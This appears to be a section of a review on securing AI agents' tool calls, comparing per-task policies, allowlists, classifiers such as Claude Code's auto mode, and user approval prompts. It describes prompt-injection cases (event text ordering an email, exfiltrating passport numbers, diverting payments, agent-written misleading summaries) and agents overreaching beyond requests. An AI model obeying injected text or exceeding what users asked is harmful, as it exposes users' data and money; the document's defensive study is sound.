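In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a model write the policy before the agent reads anything, to protect it from hostile text. The model is given only the user's request and the list of tools. It records which tools the task needs, any inputs the request determines and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy in a few millionths of a second. In one test, a user asked who was invited to an event, and text in the event's description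 told the agent to send an email. The code blocked the email because the policy allowed only calendar and contact lookups.

Replaying old GPT-4o runs through the full system cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the system also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Shavit then let the agent freely read the user's own data and dropped the rules about order. This version blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and had an attack success rate of 4.3%.

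That comparison is too favourable, because the 4.3% counts every flagged call as stopped, while the 8.8% leaves out calls that were flagged but not blocked. The system flagged or blocked calls in 27.6% of harmless tasks. A second model that reviewed the flagged calls reduced this to 21.1% without releasing any harmful calls. In a trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the defence, so the benefit for newer models is unknown.

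A simple list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, but such lists look more effective on AgentDojo than they are. *ToolFence* (2026) sorted AgentDojo's attacks by the tool they needed and found 524 that used a different tool from the user's task, which a list can stop, and only 85 that misused the same tool. In the flight example, the payment tool has to be on the list, so the list would not stop an attacker from misusing that tool to take money.

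The model that writes the policy can also misread the request. For Ana's flight, it might leave out the calendar, and the code would then block a sensible check for clashes. It might also allow emails in case the user wants to thank Ana, and a stranger's text could then trick the model into emailing data out. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues called too many tools when a request was vague. A model with that habit could also write the extra tools into the policy, and the code would then allow them.

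Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of ScopeGate's policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. A person then has to write the policy, and people also leave gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into code that checks each call. On AgentDojo, one attack got past these checks and created a false calendar event because a coded rule was looser than the policy sentence it came from. In another, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid this. Other attacks diverted payments to payees the system already knew.

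Fixing permissions early causes a different problem when a task changes along the way. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which tools are plausible at each step. If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, ActGuard looks for hostile text instead of automatically blocking the call. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require changes of plan, this kept task completion close to its level without attacks. However, the method again relies on a model to decide which text is malicious.

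Another approach is to have a model judge each call as it comes up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results, which might contain an attack, or the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval. In the first published tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

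In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history. Hiding tool results from the classifier also limits what it can check. It could see that the user wanted Ana's flight, but it couldn't read her email to check which flight that was.

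### Asking the user

Most of these rules leave the decision to the user when code or a model can't make it. In principle the user is the right person to ask, because only they know for certain what they meant. Whether their answer protects them depends on what the approval prompt shows and how many they have already seen.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products display little more than "Allow this action?", while most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Even an exact command may not make its effect clear. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 incident reports involved uninformative prompts. One prompt was for running a file called "setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it permitted whatever code the file contained.

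A summary is easier to read, but it can mislead if the agent writes it. An assistant tricked by a hostile email may describe a payment to the attacker as "pay for Ana's flight". Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason. Code should therefore build the approval prompt from the call itself and show the payee, amount and date. For this request, it should also show the line in Ana's email that the flight number came from, because the payment details alone don't show whether the assistant picked the right flight.

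Even a good permission prompt protects less once users are in the habit of approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

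The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. But the gap is very large. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

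People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

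| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but participants approved 46% of them. The people who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since people might well want the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. The assistant was also overeager rather than under attack, and no real money was at stake.

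These participants saw at most 18 prompts, which were written in plain language and stated any amount or recipient. This may partly explain why they refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were too different to compare directly. People may also pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked about each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

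Software that remembers the user's answers can prompt less often, but it can also allow too much. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. When the software offered permissions with limits, participants chose them 3.5 times as often. For the flight assistant, such a permission might cover two airlines up to €300.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. It also recommends separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, if a user rejects a payment to Airline B, the assistant needs to know whether to try Airline A or stop booking. The recommendations are based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

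### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it stops | Useful work it blocks | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks on each call | Payees and amounts outside the limits | Payments to anyone new | The developer |
| Dropping privileges | Use of the user's authority after reading a stranger's text | Most tasks that act on an email | The platform, which must track who wrote what |
| Rule of Two | Attacks that need all three properties | Unattended tasks that need all three | The developer |
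| Isolation | One tool's text directly controlling another tool | Tasks whose tools need to exchange free text | The platform |
| A policy for each task | Tools and inputs the request didn't seem to need | Steps the policy's writer didn't foresee | A model, or a person who writes or checks each policy |
| Destination checks | Data or money going to unknown recipients | Recipients named only in free text | The platform, using fields that suppliers label |
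| User approval | Whatever the user notices | Anything that comes up while the user is away | The user |

No single party has all the information needed to decide whether to allow Ana's flight booking. The developer can limit the assistant to known airlines but can't know which flight Ana meant. Ana can recognise the flight, but she shouldn't have to inspect every mailbox search. A reasonable division is for the assistant to search freely, for code to refuse unknown payees and prices above €300, and for Ana to confirm once, just before payment, with the fare and her own request on the screen.
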